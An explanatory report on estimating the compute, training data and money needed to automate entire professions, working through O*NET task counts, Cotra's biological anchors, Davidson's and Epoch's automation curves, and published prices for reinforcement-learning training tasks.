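# How much compute and data it would take to automate a whole profession

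## What an estimate for a whole job has to count

An estimate of what it would take to automate a profession has to count the computing power, specially made training data and human effort needed for AI to do everything that employers pay the profession's members to do. The estimate can be given as a sum of money or an amount of computing. It is harder to tell whether a figure for one job holds for any other.

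Advanced mathematics became the main test case partly because AI made large advances in it during 2026, proving conjectures that had been open for decades, so there are now results whose compute and data needs can be estimated. Mathematical results are also unusually easy to check. When someone writes a proof in Lean, a programming language made for the purpose, a computer can verify every step. This also makes mathematics easier to teach to a model. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI, report that mathematics exercises are relatively easy to produce because the answers are verifiable and the developer usually doesn't have to build software around them. One founder told them that such exercises transfer less well to other capabilities, so mathematics may be unrepresentative even though it is the best-documented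 case.

### Work tasks and whole roles

Economists usually study automation one task at a time. In a review of the literature, Epoch AI quotes the economist David Autor's very broad definition of a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output". It explains that researchers work at this level because technology has dramatically changed what secretaries and software engineers do without automating either occupation entirely.

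Most of this research takes its list of tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Release 31.0 has 1,016 occupations and 18,838 task statements, about 18.5 per occupation. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, counted 18,796 statements in an earlier release, also about 18.5 per occupation. Each statement describes one duty in a sentence and belongs to exactly one occupation. According to O*NET's *Task Statements*, a task is "core" if its relevance score is at least 67% and its average importance rating is at least 3.0, and "supplemental" otherwise.

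A work task in this sense is much smaller than a whole role, which is everything an employer pays a person to do, including choosing, checking and explaining the work. For example, O*NET's entry for *Mathematicians* lists twelve tasks, which include extending knowledge in areas such as algebra or geometry, mentoring, keeping up with journals and conferences, presenting results, building models for business and engineering, and designing and deciphering encryption systems. None of them covers picking a problem that deserves years of effort or refereeing a colleague's proof. Yet 55% of those surveyed said they had a lot of freedom to set their own tasks, priorities and goals, so choosing what to work on is part of the job.

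O*NET classifies most people who do mathematics at universities as *Mathematical Science Teachers, Postsecondary*, not as mathematicians. That occupation had 58,900 jobs in 2024, compared with 2,400 for mathematicians. Only one of its 23 tasks is conducting and publishing research, and the rest are mostly work such as lecturing, grading, holding office hours and serving on committees. A claim that AI has automated mathematics could therefore refer to most of a mathematician's job or to a small part of a postsecondary teacher's.

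The two lists also overlap. Both include keeping up with the field by reading, talking to colleagues and going to conferences, in nearly the same words, and O*NET counts this as two tasks. O*NET also groups its 18,838 tasks under 2,087 "detailed work activities" that occupations can share. Adding up the compute and data for every task separately will count much of the same learning several times. Using the activities instead means assuming that a model able to write reports in one occupation can write them in all the others. Because there are about nine tasks for each activity, this choice alone can change an economy-wide estimate by a factor of nine.

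### How a model learns a piece of work

Developers train a general-purpose model in stages. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model learns to predict very large amounts of existing text and other data. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on data for a particular kind of work, such as an expert's worked solutions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes many attempts at an exercise, and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well.

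RL needs a supply of training tasks, which somebody has to make. Each training task consists of an instruction and a grader, which is a test, program or second model that scores an attempt. The model works inside an environment, a simulated setting such as a code repository or a copy of an office program. Barber and Denain give the example of an Excel clone in which the model has to build a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. One such environment might support hundreds of training tasks. The total cost depends heavily on how many training tasks a single O*NET work task needs. A training task typically sells for $200 to $2,000, so at those prices fifty would cost $10,000 to $100,000, and fifty thousand would cost $10 million to $100 million.

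A rollout is one complete attempt by the model at a training task. Each task takes many rollouts, because common forms of RL improve the model by comparing better and worse attempts at the same task. If all the attempts succeed, or all fail, the model learns nothing. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a minimum success rate of around 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. At these minimum rates, nearly all the compute goes into failed attempts.

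Computing is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Converting FLOP into money requires a price for computing, which changes from year to year.

### The sum

One piece of accounting covers all of this:

> total cost = shared model training + the sum over work tasks of (training data + training compute) + volume of work × running cost + human checking and integration

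Running cost, or inference cost, is the cost of the compute a trained model uses each time it does a piece of work. The last item in the formula combines two expenses that behave differently, so the table lists them separately.

| Term | What the money buys | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model training | Pretraining and general RL for a model that serves many occupations | Once per model |
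| Training data | Training tasks, environments and graders for one work task | Once, plus replacements |
| Training compute | Rollouts and updates on those training tasks | Once per model |
| Volume × running cost | Compute for every proof, report or program the model produces | With each piece of work |
| Human checking | People's time spent reviewing and correcting output | With each piece of work they review |
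| Integration | Connecting the model to an employer's systems and reorganising work around it | Mostly once per employer |

Some development costs recur. Li and colleagues include upkeep in their development costs because a deployed model needs monitoring and retraining as its data ages. Developers also have to replace training tasks as the model improves. According to one account in Barber and Denain, a developer might discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time and move on to harder ones.

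The shared term is the largest single item and the hardest to assign. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), acquiring the data, labour and computing to develop a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A company spends more than that each year because it also pays for research. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on running its models.

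The same general model serves every occupation, so its cost per worker depends on how many workers it is divided among. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) counts 2,030 mathematicians and 155 million employees in all. A hypothetical $500 million model would cost about $246,000 per mathematician, nearly two years' pay, if charged to mathematicians alone, but only about $3 per worker if spread over all employees. Many calculations take the general model as given and leave out its cost. That is reasonable when estimating the cost of automating the next occupation, but it greatly underestimates the cost of reaching this point.

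Leaving out the later terms is the opposite mistake, and it has become more serious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that earlier improvements came largely from bigger models, more data and more computing in initial training, while recent ones have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computing at the time of use. A count of pretraining FLOP therefore covers a shrinking share of the total.

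The closest published version of this accounting is the cost model that Li and colleagues built for computer vision. For each work task, they add up the costs of an engineering team, data, training compute (which grows with the size of the vision model and the number of training steps) and inference. The cost model has no term for shared training because its firms start from a system that someone else has already trained.

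They do have a term for the human labour left over, and it is worth setting out. Call δ the share of a worker's time on a task that the technology could in principle take over, and r the fraction of that share it actually saves. The labour still needed, as a proportion of the original, is then

> δ(1 − r) + (1 − δ)

If AI could help with 60% of a task (δ = 0.6) and saved three quarters of the time on that part (r = 0.75), the employer would still pay for 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4, or 55%, of the old hours. Even with r at 1, 40% would remain. An estimate for a whole role has to count what it would take to bring both δ and r to 1 on every task. That includes checking the output, because the employer is still paying for part of the role as long as a person has to read the output before anyone relies on it.

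### Who shares the one-off costs

One-off costs do not grow with the amount of work, so whether they pay depends on how much work there is to spread them over. Leaving interest aside, the time needed to recover them is

> years to recover = one-off cost ÷ (number of workers × (annual pay − recurring cost of one worker's output))

Suppose training a model for an occupation cost $1 billion, and running and checking it cost half of what the workers now earn. Both numbers are invented, but the employment figures are real. For the 2,030 mathematicians, who earn an average of $129,260, the savings would repay the training cost in about seven and a half years. For the 58,900 postsecondary mathematics teachers, who earn a median of $79,940, it would take about five months. For software developers, it would take about three days, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 1,687,890 of them, earning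 an average of $148,100.

This assumes that one supplier serves the whole occupation. A firm that trains a system only for its own staff has to recover the entire one-off cost from its own wage bill, and Li and colleagues point out that separate firms doing this each pay for the same development. A provider that sells one system to all of them pays for development once, though its running costs still rise with use. The estimate should therefore count workers across all of the provider's customers. That number can be larger than the American figures suggest, because the Bureau's count excludes the self-employed and everyone abroad.

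Payroll is also only a rough guide to what the work is worth. Li and colleagues count only labour savings, leaving out better-than-human quality and entirely new products. That simplification may be tolerable for most office work, but it is a poor one for mathematics, because the value of a new theorem has little to do with the salaries of the few thousand people whose job title is mathematician. On wages alone, mathematics would be one of the last places to spend a billion dollars. Developers started with mathematics and coding anyway, probably more because the results were easy to grade than because of the wages at stake.

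### Four assumptions

Anyone who carries an estimate from one occupation to another, or from this year's models to next year's, has to make four assumptions.

1. The task list is complete. Any part of the job that is missing from the list enters the sum at a cost of zero. Li and colleagues explicitly hold the list fixed. In practice it moves: O*NET's current release has 338 "emerging tasks" proposed for future data collection, and automation itself can create tasks or destroy them.

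2. Someone, or some program, can grade the results. RL cannot start without a grader. Where good work is a matter of judgement, the cost of making one is uncertain, and passing a test may not be the same as doing the job well.

3. Training transfers. A model practises on a limited set of exercises and then has to handle cases outside that set, and perhaps neighbouring work tasks too. The less it transfers, the more training tasks each work task needs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes generalisation from RL as "fairly limited" so far.

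4. Costs at today's margin hold at the next. The estimator takes what the last task, or the last gain in accuracy, cost and applies it to the one after. Diminishing returns would make the next step dearer. Cheaper computing, or learning methods that need fewer examples, would make it cheaper, and the range here is enormous: by Epoch AI's figures, the running cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level.

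## Estimates of the total training compute for human-level work

One way to estimate what it would take to automate a profession is to ignore its individual tasks and ask how much compute it would take to train a single model that could do any human work. This would give a value for the shared training term in the sum. It would also set an upper limit on the training compute for any one job, such as mathematics, because the same model could do that job too.

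Three forecasts have shaped this top-down method. They were mostly meant to predict when and how fast AI would transform the economy, so none of them estimates the compute needed to automate a particular occupation. Each later forecast builds on the earlier ones, which means an error in the first can carry through to the last.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would have taken to train a transformative AI, or TAI, with the methods of 2020. She had in mind a model that could raise the economy's growth rate about tenfold, either by standing in for almost any worker or by doing the hardest parts of science and engineering. Nobody had built one, so she used the human brain as a guide to its size. Her main formula multiplies three quantities:

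> training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the compute the model uses per "subjective second", the amount of thinking a person does in one second. H is the horizon, the number of subjective seconds of experience it takes to find out whether a change has made the model better. The last term is the number of such stretches of experience the model needs. It grows with P, the number of parameters (the values that training sets).

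For F, Cotra started from an estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and multiplied it by ten, because she thought 2020 designs were somewhat less efficient than the brain. This gave 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. To get P from F, she noted that neural networks typically perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. She guessed from how fast people talk, read and react that a model working at human speed would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs per second. She settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gave 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

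In one of Cotra's worked examples, K is 1,700 and α is 0.8. A model of this size then needs about 6 × 10¹⁴ stretches of experience, and the formula gives roughly 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP per second of horizon. Her full calculation uses probability distributions instead of single values and gives a lower figure. *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, rounds her result to H × 10³⁰ FLOP.

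The estimate then depends on the horizon, H, which Cotra called her "biggest source of uncertainty". It is 10³⁰ FLOP for a horizon of one second and 10³⁶ FLOP for a horizon of a million seconds, or about 12 days. She divided the possible horizons into three ranges and added three other anchors that use biology differently.

| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much compute as a brain uses while growing up, with an allowance for worse algorithms | 10²⁸ | 5% |
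| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, with a horizon of years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that even the evolution anchor was too low.

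Her case for long horizons starts from how slowly models learn. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while human professionals practise for a few years. To replace an arbitrary worker, a model would have to learn new skills about as fast as people do. Evolution selected for that ability over whole generations, so each useful training signal might also take months or years of subjective time.

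Cotra also listed ways around this. People can reward a promising move before anyone knows the outcome. A model might learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together, or apply what it learned on short tasks to long ones. Some work also needs only short horizons. Her example was customer service, where the right reply usually depends on what the caller has just said.

### From a threshold to a curve

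Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, added a second point to the scale. He estimated the compute for AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, as well as for AI that could do all of them. A task counts if automating it would be profitable and an organisation could make the necessary changes within a year. He measured the distance between the two points in effective compute:

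> effective compute of the largest training run = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Software quality here means how much an algorithm achieves per FLOP, relative to the algorithms of 2020. If a new method halves the FLOP needed for a given result, the same hardware provides twice as much effective compute.

Davidson's best guess was 10³⁶ effective FLOP for all cognitive tasks and 10³² for 20% of them, a gap of four orders of magnitude. He considered anything from one to eight plausible because the evidence conflicted. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, which implies a gap of about five orders of magnitude. The relation between brain size and intelligence implied only about two. The gap would be more than five if short-horizon training were enough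 for the first 20% of tasks but the rest needed long-horizon training. It could be smaller if automating part of a job is awkward, because employers might then not use AI at all until it was nearly good enough for the whole job.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, turns the two points into a complete curve. Its tasks form a continuous line from easiest to hardest. Up to a certain level of effective compute, the automated share stays at its starting value, f₀. Beyond that level it rises in a straight line against the logarithm of effective compute, C, until it reaches 100% at T:

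> automated share = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ T + Δ) ÷ Δ

Δ is the width of the rising part in orders of magnitude. C is the effective compute of the largest training run, adjusted upwards if the model also gets extra compute while it runs. By default, a hundredfold increase in running compute substitutes for a tenfold increase in training compute.

The default T is about 3 × 10³⁶, and the permitted range is 10³³ to 10⁴¹. The starting share is 10%, and the largest run at the start of 2025 is 5 × 10²⁵. Δ is set at 55% of the distance between that run and T, or about 5.9 orders of magnitude. Automation therefore starts rising at about 4 × 10³⁰ effective FLOP, and each further tenfold increase automates another 15% of all tasks.

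These totals are unaffordable with present technology. *GATE* starts with hardware that performs 10¹⁸ FLOP a year per dollar of purchase price. Reaching T within a year would take about $3 × 10¹⁸ worth of chips, roughly 30,000 times the world's annual output. But the default limits on future progress allow hardware to become 100,000 times better and software 10,000 times better. At those limits, the same training run would need about $3 billion worth of chips. Any price for full automation based on these thresholds therefore depends mostly on how fast hardware and software are forecast to improve.

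### Comparing the forecasts with 2026

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The growth has been uneven. Each new GPT model used to be about a hundred times larger than the last, a pattern that would have put GPT-5 at 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI broke this pattern in 2025 after the very large GPT-4.5 disappointed.

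The biggest developers publish few figures, so estimates for 2026 start from their hardware. A training run that used 300 megawatts of late-2025 data centres for three months, with the chips at 40% of their peak speed, would take about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest models of 2026 probably took roughly that much. Extending the fivefold trend from Grok 4 gives an estimate a few times higher, which is a small difference on this scale.

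Comparing this with the thresholds requires adjusting for improvements in algorithms, which the early forecasts got most wrong. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, draws on John Crox's check of Davidson's model against Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew about 10.7-fold a year, with a factor of 3.6 from more compute and 3.0 from better algorithms. Their forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly close, but they had expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year.

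Cotra relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months. She assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower, and admitted that she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". Over six years, growth of 10.7-fold a year produces a total nearly 700 times larger than growth of 3.6-fold a year.

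If algorithms improved threefold a year for six years, a training run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 is worth about 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 methods. This estimate is rough because measured rates of algorithmic progress vary by about a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. The 2026 run's effective compute is about a hundred times the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor, which now looks too low because models still cannot do all human work. Her short-horizon median is only about ten times higher than the run's effective compute, while her medium-horizon median is more than four orders of magnitude higher. At 10.7-fold growth a year, effective compute would pass Davidson's 20% mark in late 2028 and his 100% mark in 2032, even without AI speeding up the research. When Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's full model, which includes that speed-up, the result was full automation in 2030.

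The default curve in *GATE* is harder to test. It counts effective compute from the start of 2025, so two years of better algorithms multiply the 2026 run by about eight. The maximum allowance for extra compute when running the model multiplies the result by about another 300, to roughly 3 × 10³⁰. The table applies the formula to this figure with three values of T.

| Compute for full automation (T) | Reason for the choice | Automated share in late 2026 |
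|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10³⁶ | Default | 10% |
| 1.3 × 10³⁴ | Default, reduced for algorithmic progress from 2020 to 2025 | 30% |
| 10³³ | Bottom of the permitted range | 44% |

The middle row corrects an apparent inconsistency. The default T comes from Cotra, who assumed 2020 algorithms, but the model measures effective compute in 2025 terms, and its documentation mentions no conversion. The results differ too much for the curve to be much use in estimating how much compute a given level of automation requires. They are also hard to check because, as Davidson acknowledges, it is difficult to measure what percentage of cognitive tasks AI can perform.

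### What the proofs mean for the estimates

Models trained with around this much compute now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. One of Cotra's examples of long-horizon training was a model that spends a few subjective years trying to prove a theorem before a person gives it feedback. Her median for that kind of training was 10³⁸ FLOP, about a hundred million times the 2026 level even after adjusting for algorithms. The models also appear to be smaller than she assumed. By rough estimates, the largest has 10¹³ parameters, a thirtieth of her figure for a brain-sized network.

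So proving hard theorems did not require training on that scale. The most likely explanation is one of the shortcuts she had listed, since a proof consists of short steps that a model can learn separately and then combine. This weakens the case for long horizons in work that can be divided the same way, but weakens it less for work in which nobody can tell whether a step was right until months later, such as choosing a research programme.

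The 10²⁷ FLOP figure is not an estimate of the training compute needed to automate a mathematician. The developers trained these models for many purposes, so a smaller run aimed at mathematics might have been enough for the proofs. The figure also leaves out the compute the models used to search for the proofs. And most of the tasks on the mathematician's list can't be tested with a proof.

The proofs also don't fit well with a single ranking of tasks from easy to hard. Few people in 2020 would have put research mathematics among the easiest tenth or third of all work. Keeping the curve requires moving it there after the fact, and then the ranking can no longer be used to predict anything about the next profession.

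### Relating compute to the length of tasks

A more empirical approach uses measurements of what models can do instead of biological comparisons. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In 2025 an independent forecaster plotted these lengths against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Across frontier models, ten times as much compute was associated with tasks about five times as long. Using only four GPT models gave a closer fit, but the same increase in compute was associated with tasks only 3.2 times as long.

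That difference matters a lot for whole jobs. Moving from a model that can handle an eight-hour task to one that can handle a task that takes a person a working year (2,000 hours) would require about 3,000 times as much training compute according to the first line, and about 50,000 times as much according to the second. The forecaster extended the first line much further, to tasks that would take a person a century, and got about 10³⁵ FLOP, which is close to Davidson's threshold. The agreement is weak support because almost all of that line lies beyond the data.

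The forecaster no longer relies on the result. After developers began training models to reason at length before answering, the length of tasks models could do rose faster than the regression predicted, and Epoch AI had no accurate compute figures for the recent closed models. The forecaster could either use a line fitted to models from before this change or do a new analysis of open models, but has not done the latter. The regression also didn't separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms. Qwen2 72B took about as much compute to train as GPT-3.5 but could do much longer tasks, so some of the apparent effect of compute came from later release dates.

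METR's task length and Cotra's horizon are also different quantities, though both are called "time horizon". METR measures how long a task a finished model can do, while Cotra's H is how much experience training needs before it gets a useful signal. A model trained on short exercises may still manage long tasks, so METR's results cannot establish how long H has to be. The review on Astral Codex Ten nevertheless treats task length as evidence about H, and concludes that the seconds-long anchor is ruled out because models already do tasks that take people hours.

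### Whether one number can stand for many jobs

All three forecasts turn differences between jobs into differences in compute. *GATE* acknowledges that its model leaves out the availability and quality of data, as well as distinctions such as the one between manual and cognitive work. Davidson also leaves out data and training environments. Two jobs that need equally capable models can still differ greatly in how much recorded work exists to learn from and how easy it is to grade an attempt, and more compute will not provide a way to grade attempts where none exists.

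The share of tasks automated is also a poor guide to the share of jobs automated. At O*NET's average of 18.5 tasks per occupation, automating 90% of all tasks would fully automate only about 14% of occupations if the hard tasks were scattered at random, because most occupations would still have at least one task left. Half of occupations would be fully automated only when the share of tasks reached 96%, which happens at more than half of T on the default curve. Tasks within a real job tend to resemble each other, so the hard ones are not scattered at random, and some occupations would be fully automated earlier. Even so, on these curves most of the compute needed to automate a typical occupation goes to its last few tasks.

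The strongest argument for using one compute estimate across many jobs is that the jobs share most of their training. Cotra describes a view on which pretraining accounts for nearly all the training compute. On this view, the model learns concepts during pretraining that apply to many skills, and each skill then needs very little fine-tuning. If so, one figure is a reasonable estimate for the shared training, and the differences between jobs require only small corrections. Developers already sell the same general models for programming, mathematics and office work, which offers some support for this view.

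Cotra was unsure whether this view was right, and she calculated how much the compute estimate depends on it. Suppose a fraction q of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on up to skills that play out over decades. If short skills transfer well, q can be high. Lowering q from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years and the compute required by a factor of about 150,000. If even 1% of training had to consist of year-long episodes, the average horizon would be at least three and a half days.

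The reply was also stronger when pretraining made up almost all of the cost. By 2025 RL, which uses purpose-made training tasks, was possibly approaching pretraining in its share of chip time. FLOP totals understate that share because the model generates its attempts one token at a time during RL, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. They might reach 12% of their peak speed, compared with 40% in pretraining. At those speeds, if a developer divided its chip time equally between the two, RL would make up less than a quarter of the FLOP but half the cost.

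## Calculating the training bill from the price of each task

Another way to estimate the cost of RL is to price one training task and multiply by the number of tasks a large run would use. This method includes the specially made data that the top-down forecasts leave out. The best-known version is from Mechanize, a start-up that sells RL environments to AI developers. In 2025 Mechanize published one calculation of how many tasks a large run needs and another of how much compute goes into each task. It concluded from both that developers should buy more and better tasks. That would also help Mechanize's sales, so the individual steps are worth checking.

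### How many tasks a large run would use

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, started from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in January 2025. By their figures, its RL stage used about 600,000 mathematics problems and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. If a person needs five minutes for each problem, the whole set amounts to 50,000 hours, or about six years of work without a break. They then scaled the run up a thousandfold, to roughly what a leading developer was spending on pretraining:

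> 6 years × (6 × 10²⁶ FLOP ÷ 6 × 10²³ FLOP) = 6,000 years of human task-time

Because several inputs were uncertain, they gave 10,000 years as the likely order of magnitude.

These are continuous years of 8,760 hours, whereas a working year has about 2,000. The lower figure of 6,000 years is therefore 53 million hours, or about 26,000 working years, and the higher figure of 10,000 years is about 44,000 working years. Barnett and colleagues compare the higher figure with the effort that went into Windows Server 2008 or the video game GTA V, each on the order of 10,000 years. Estimates of software effort normally count working years. If these do, the higher figure is equivalent to about four such projects.

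Task-time also measures how long people would take to do the tasks, which can be very different from how long it takes to create them. A mathematician can spend minutes writing a problem that takes a day to solve. A simple office chore may need a week of programming before a computer can grade it.

The scaling assumes that the larger run would make as many attempts at each problem, and as many passes through the set, as R1's training did. Barnett and colleagues say there is little data on this. If developers spent four times as much compute on each hour of task-time, 1,500 years of task-time would be enough. The estimate would fall by the same factor if R1 had learned from a quarter as many problems as Barnett and colleagues thought.

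Barnett and colleagues wanted so many tasks because they expected variety to make models more general. OpenAI's GPT-3 could handle many kinds of work without special training because its pretraining was so broad. In 2025, skills learned through RL still failed in situations outside the training set, and Barnett and colleagues predicted that thousands of varied environments would fix this. The 6,000 years are therefore an estimate for one general model. Split evenly over O*NET's 18,838 work tasks, they would come to about 2,800 hours of practice per task, but nobody knows whether an even split is close to right.

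### What one task costs in compute

Two months later, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated what a developer spends on letting a model practise a single task:

> 500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 rollouts = $480 per training run

A token is a word or part of a word, and $15 was the price xAI charged customers for a million tokens of Grok 4's output. The figure of 64 rollouts follows DeepSeek-R1. The token count was a forecast by Erdil and colleagues, who expected transcripts to reach half a million tokens within a year. Attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing exercises taken from real software, averaged about 20,000 tokens, while attempts at the more advanced tasks Mechanize worked with averaged around 100,000, and transcripts were growing about fivefold a year.

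They also assumed a developer would use each task five times across its research and production runs, which brings the total to $2,400. With the 100,000-token transcripts of August 2025, the same total was $480, which led to their advice to spend at least about $500 on each task.

The advice depends on data and compute being complementary. A developer that spends $2,400 on attempts at a badly made $100 task wastes much of that money. This is a good reason to pay for some quality, but the right amount depends on how much better a task gets with each extra dollar, so spending on the task and on attempts needn't be about equal. If a model learns nearly as much from a $300 task as from a $3,000 one, the developer should buy ten of the cheaper kind.

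Later evidence makes two of the inputs less certain. In *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, a 2026 discussion among Mechanize staff Niederman, Yang and Erdil, Erdil says a typical RL run uses a task "maybe a couple of times", because too much repetition makes the model generalise worse. If a developer retired the task after two uses, the compute would cost $960.

The other input is transcript length. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Transcripts for any fixed task are getting shorter, but developers keep moving to harder tasks, so the average transcript in training may still be growing.

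### Putting the two calculations together

Mechanize did not multiply its two results, but we can do so by assuming a task length. If each task would take a person eight hours, 53 million hours is about 6.6 million tasks. At $480 each, one training run would cost about $3.2 billion in compute. The $2,400 figure doesn't apply here because it covers five uses, and so about five times as many FLOP.

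We can compare this result with the cost of buying 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP directly. Suppose a chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second rents for $2 an hour, roughly the going rate for Nvidia's H100 in 2025. At 40% of peak speed, as in pretraining, the run would cost about $830 million. At 12%, which may be more realistic for RL, it would cost about $2.8 billion. The price per token and the price per FLOP therefore give similar answers if the chips run at 12% of peak speed.

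Some of that agreement comes from setting the task length at eight hours. The two methods match exactly if half a million tokens of a model's work corresponds to 9 to 30 hours of a person's, depending on chip speed. With R1's five-minute problems, there would be 630 million tasks, and at $480 each the bill would be an implausible $300 billion. Short problems take far fewer tokens, so a price per task applies only to tasks of similar length.

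The tasks could cost more than the compute. If a developer followed Mechanize's advice and paid $2,400 per task, 6.6 million tasks would cost about $16 billion. The compute would cost that much only if the developer used the whole collection five times.

### A lower estimate

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research made a similar calculation in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He guessed that a long rollout on a hard software task costs between $0.10 and $1, and that a developer might do 100 to 1,000 rollouts per task, for a total of $10 to $1,000 of compute. Like Mechanize, he thought it reasonable to spend an amount of the same order of magnitude on making the task.

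Mechanize's 320 rollouts (64 attempts, repeated five times) are well within his range. Nearly all of the disagreement is about the price of a rollout, which is $7.50 in Mechanize's calculation and at most $1 in his.

One reason is that Greenblatt was thinking of an average over everything a developer trains on, including many smaller tasks that need little reasoning. Another is that the price customers pay for tokens includes a markup over the developer's own costs, which could easily account for a factor of three. Without a markup of that size, Mechanize's rollout would cost $2.50, and if it were also 200,000 tokens long instead of 500,000, it would cost $1.

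Erdil and colleagues used the customer price because compute used for training can't serve customers, so the lost sales are part of the cost. This reasoning only works if the developer could have sold all of that output without lowering its price. In the combined example, the model writes about 2 × 10¹⁴ tokens, and a seller with that many extra tokens would probably have to offer a discount. The lower price is better for estimating what a developer actually pays.

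Greenblatt also worked out what a large budget would buy. In 2025 the biggest AI companies were spending up to tens of billions of dollars a year, so a twentieth of one company's spending could be $1 billion. That would pay for 10 million environments (his term for what is mostly a single training task) at $100 each, 1 million at $1,000 or 100,000 at $10,000. About an hour of a decent software engineer's time costs $100. To buy 6.6 million eight-hour tasks with $1 billion, the developer could pay at most about $150 for each. At that price, people would need to make the tasks in batches, with one piece of work producing many variants.

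He expected companies to actually spend closer to a tenth as much on environments as on RL compute. Companies can buy more compute from an established industry, but nobody knows how to expand the production of good tasks as quickly.

### What developers pay

The most direct evidence on American prices is still the interviews that Barber and Denain published in January 2026. The evidence on Chinese prices is more recent. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), gives the prices that model developers in China pay for records of people using software. Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) gives the fees that platforms belonging to Alibaba and ByteDance pay professionals for tasks that can take hours. The dollar amounts for China in the table assume seven yuan to the dollar.

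| What the money buys | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One training task | $200–$2,000; rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One record of a user's actions, China | 1,000–3,000 yuan ($140–$430) | 虎嗅网 |
| One record of a complete piece of work, China | About 10,000 yuan ($1,400) | 虎嗅网 |
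| A professional's fee for one task, China | 100–500 yuan ($14–$70) | Novaknown |

A simulated copy of a website adds little to the cost of each task. If a $20,000 copy supports 200 tasks, it adds $100 to each one, and the developer can reuse it for later models. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. At $20,000 each, even 500 would cost only $10 million. A $300,000 copy of Slack would add $1,500 to each of 200 tasks, so the developer would want to write many more tasks for it.

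Two founders told Barber and Denain that customers pay four to five times as much for exclusive tasks, which the supplier agrees not to sell to anyone else. A $2,000 exclusive task might therefore have taken no more work than one that sells for $400 or $500 to several developers. An estimate of one developer's spending should use the price that developer pays, but an estimate for society as a whole should count each task once, however many developers buy it.

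Suppliers spend most of their money on people's time. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, gives advertised rates of $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. At those rates, $2,000 buys five hours from an attorney or almost 17 from an engineer, before the supplier pays for review or takes a profit.

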